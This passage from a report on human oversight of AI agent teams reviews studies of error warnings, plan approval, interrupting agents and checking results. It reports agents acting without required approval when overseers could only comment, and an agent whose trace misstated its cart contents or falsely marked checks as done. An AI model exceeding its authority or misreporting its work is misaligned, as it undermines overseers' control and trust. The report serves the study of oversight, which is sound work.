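Pitre and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict three errors one round before they start. The model uses how much the agents disagree, how often they change their answers or switch back, and how confident they say they are. It does not use the text of their messages.

| Predicted error | Warnings that were right | Errors predicted in advance |
|---|---|---|
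| Agreeing too early | 60% | 69% |
| Failing to recover after a disagreement | 52% | 70% |
| Failing to recover after an "unknown" answer | 88% | 74% |

This is useful, though the paper's claim of "very high recall" (the share of errors predicted) is overstated. A much simpler rule, which warned whenever the agents were split, caught 97% of the cases of early agreement, but fewer than half of its warnings were right.

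The test also overstated how reliable warnings would be in practice, because half of its 304 discussions ended in wrong answers. If the town's agents answered nine in ten questions correctly and the other rates stayed the same, they would agree too early in about 25 of 100 discussions. The official would receive about 44 warnings of this error, and 17 would be correct. Some of those 17 would concern discussions that would have reached the right answer anyway.

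Nobody has tested these warnings on human overseers. They could direct overseers' attention to the right moment, or make them less watchful when no warning appears. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an automated aid missed two fifths of the events that the aid did not flag.

### Approving a plan

An overseer can act before the agents start, while they are working, and once they have a result. Before they start, the overseer approves or corrects their plan.

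In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on the now outdated GPT-3.5 for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Those who got involved in the planning and execution could fix some faulty plans and errors. But their trust did not become a better guide to whether the result was right, and on some tasks they made the plan worse. Plausible plans seem to have misled them. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the plans containing its remaining mistakes might be even more plausible.

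*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied plans shown as diagrams of subtasks, each assigned to an AI agent for search, mathematics, code or common sense. Thirteen employees of a research lab each worked on eight plans, which could contain errors. For four of the plans, they could edit individual steps or give written feedback on the whole plan. For the other four, they could also give feedback on a selected part or have the AI merge and split steps.

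People reached the right final answer in 37 of 52 tasks with the basic tools and 33 of 52 with the richer ones. The difference may well be due to chance, and there is no sign that the richer tools improved results, though they did make editing less mentally demanding. With both sets of tools, the final plans contained nearly all the essential steps, averaging at least 2.8 out of 3. Since about a third of the answers were still wrong, approving a sensible plan can't replace checking the answer it produces.

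Participants also checked less as the sessions went on. Many examined intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired and came to trust the AI-assisted edits, they accepted outputs that merely looked plausible. The study took each person between 70 minutes and almost three hours, which is short compared with a working day.

An AI can carry out a correct instruction badly. In a separate test, He, Kim and colleagues gave a model faulty plans for mathematics problems, with precise feedback on what to fix. When the model rewrote the whole plan, the result led to the right answer 84% of the time. When it saw and rewrote only the selected part, this fell to 55%, and to 13% when the feedback asked it to add a missing step. A small correction can break the connections to other steps, so an overseer should let the model see the whole plan and run it again after each change.

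Participants in this study trained with a demonstration and one tutorial task for each set of tools. No group had more or less preparation, so the results can't show whether practice helps.

### Interrupting a discussion

While the agents are working, the overseer has to decide when to step in and what to say. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets a person pause the agents, edit an earlier message and resume the work from there. Fourteen people used it to find where a team of agents had gone wrong and to steer the team towards the right answer. They mostly gave more detailed instructions, simplified a task or changed the plan. It was still hard to tell whether an edit had made a difference, and because agents' output varies from run to run, a better second attempt may just be luck.

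*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 397 tasks for testing agents that work with people, focuses on the timing of human input. On 145 coding and research tasks, the researchers compared an agent whose human partner mostly responded to it with one whose partner also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. With the more active partner, the agent completed 27 tasks that it had otherwise failed, but failed 13 that it had otherwise completed. On research tasks alone, it gained eight successes and lost seven. The researchers attribute the new failures to input that came too early, repeated what the agent knew or distracted it.

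A separate comparison covered actions that needed permission, such as changing a customer's booking. When the partner could only authorise or block actions, the agent never took such an action without approval. When the partner could only answer questions or only comment on the work, the agent stayed within its authority in about half of the tasks. An official who wants a say over these actions should therefore require an approval step, since comments alone may not stop the agent.

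In all these runs, however, another language model, GPT-4.1, simulated the human partner. It didn't get tired or lose its place, and it had information that the agent needed. The benchmark can show which kinds of input help an agent, but not whether a real official would notice when to give them.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a report by Anthropic on people using its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do this more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. People seem to move from approving every step to watching and interrupting. This is the nearest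 thing to evidence that overseers learn with practice, but nobody measured whether the extra interruptions were justified, and people who keep using a tool may differ from those who give up. The users were also overseeing an agent that wrote code, which they could often test by running it.

### Checking a result

The most detailed evidence concerns the last point, when the agent has finished and a person must decide whether to accept its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, mostly at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and records its steps in a trace, with explanations and screenshots.

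In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium cases, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed two.

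The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the exact gaps mean little. But the participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because they often accepted a wrong answer when the steps leading to it seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

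The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with each display, and half of the results were wrong. They could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per result. The counts of wrong and correct results in the table follow from the averages in the paper.

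| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong results caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Correct results accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a correct result (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught the same number of wrong results with either display. Accuracy rose four points with the new one because they accepted two correct results that they would otherwise have rejected. The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so an organiser could have sent the doubtful cases to a second checker. With the new display, that difference disappeared.

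These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just statistically significant. The new display plausibly caused that rise because it relied on the agent's own trace to mark requirements as met. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had checked something, the participant saw a green tick. A list based on an independent check might work better. Many participants also redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays and takes more effort than most people would make every day.

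Some of the checking involved preferences as well as facts. Aquarium prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to use different prices. One of the three had also accepted five of six recipes as "probably good enough".

Participants saw a demonstration of the system but had no training in finding errors. They also checked only one agent's work. Errors would be harder to find in the work of a group, because several agents would have endorsed each wrong answer.

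### The experiment that is missing

European law will require trained overseers for high-risk AI systems, yet none of these studies shows what their training should contain. A trial could start with finished agent discussions of questions whose right answers the researchers know. Half the participants would practise on examples for an hour, looking for correct answers that the agents had dropped, tracing the agents' shared reasons back to a source, and checking one decisive claim outside the transcript. They would learn the right answer after each example. The others would spend the hour on the same examples without guidance or answers.

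Everyone would then judge 24 new discussions, eight of which had reached a wrong result. Within each group, half would see the full transcript and half only the result and the agents' sources, to test whether reading the discussion helps. Researchers would count the wrong results people caught and the right ones they rejected. They would also spread the wrong results evenly over the session to see whether checking declines as people tire.

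The trial needs about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement from the course. This assumes that untrained people catch about 54% of wrong results, as in the Microsoft study, and that individuals' true rates vary by about 15 points. At four minutes per discussion, the test would take each person a little over an hour and a half.

Interruptions have to be tested in live discussions, and researchers can rerun a discussion among agents, unlike a meeting of residents. They can save the discussion at the moment a person steps in, then run the rest of it 20 times with the interruption and 20 times without. The difference in how often the agents end up right estimates the effect of that interruption. Researchers could run the same test on a message asking the agents to recheck their evidence, sent at a random moment or whenever the early-warning model raises an alarm. If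 trained overseers do no better than these automatic messages, the town should use the messages and save its officials' time for checking the result.
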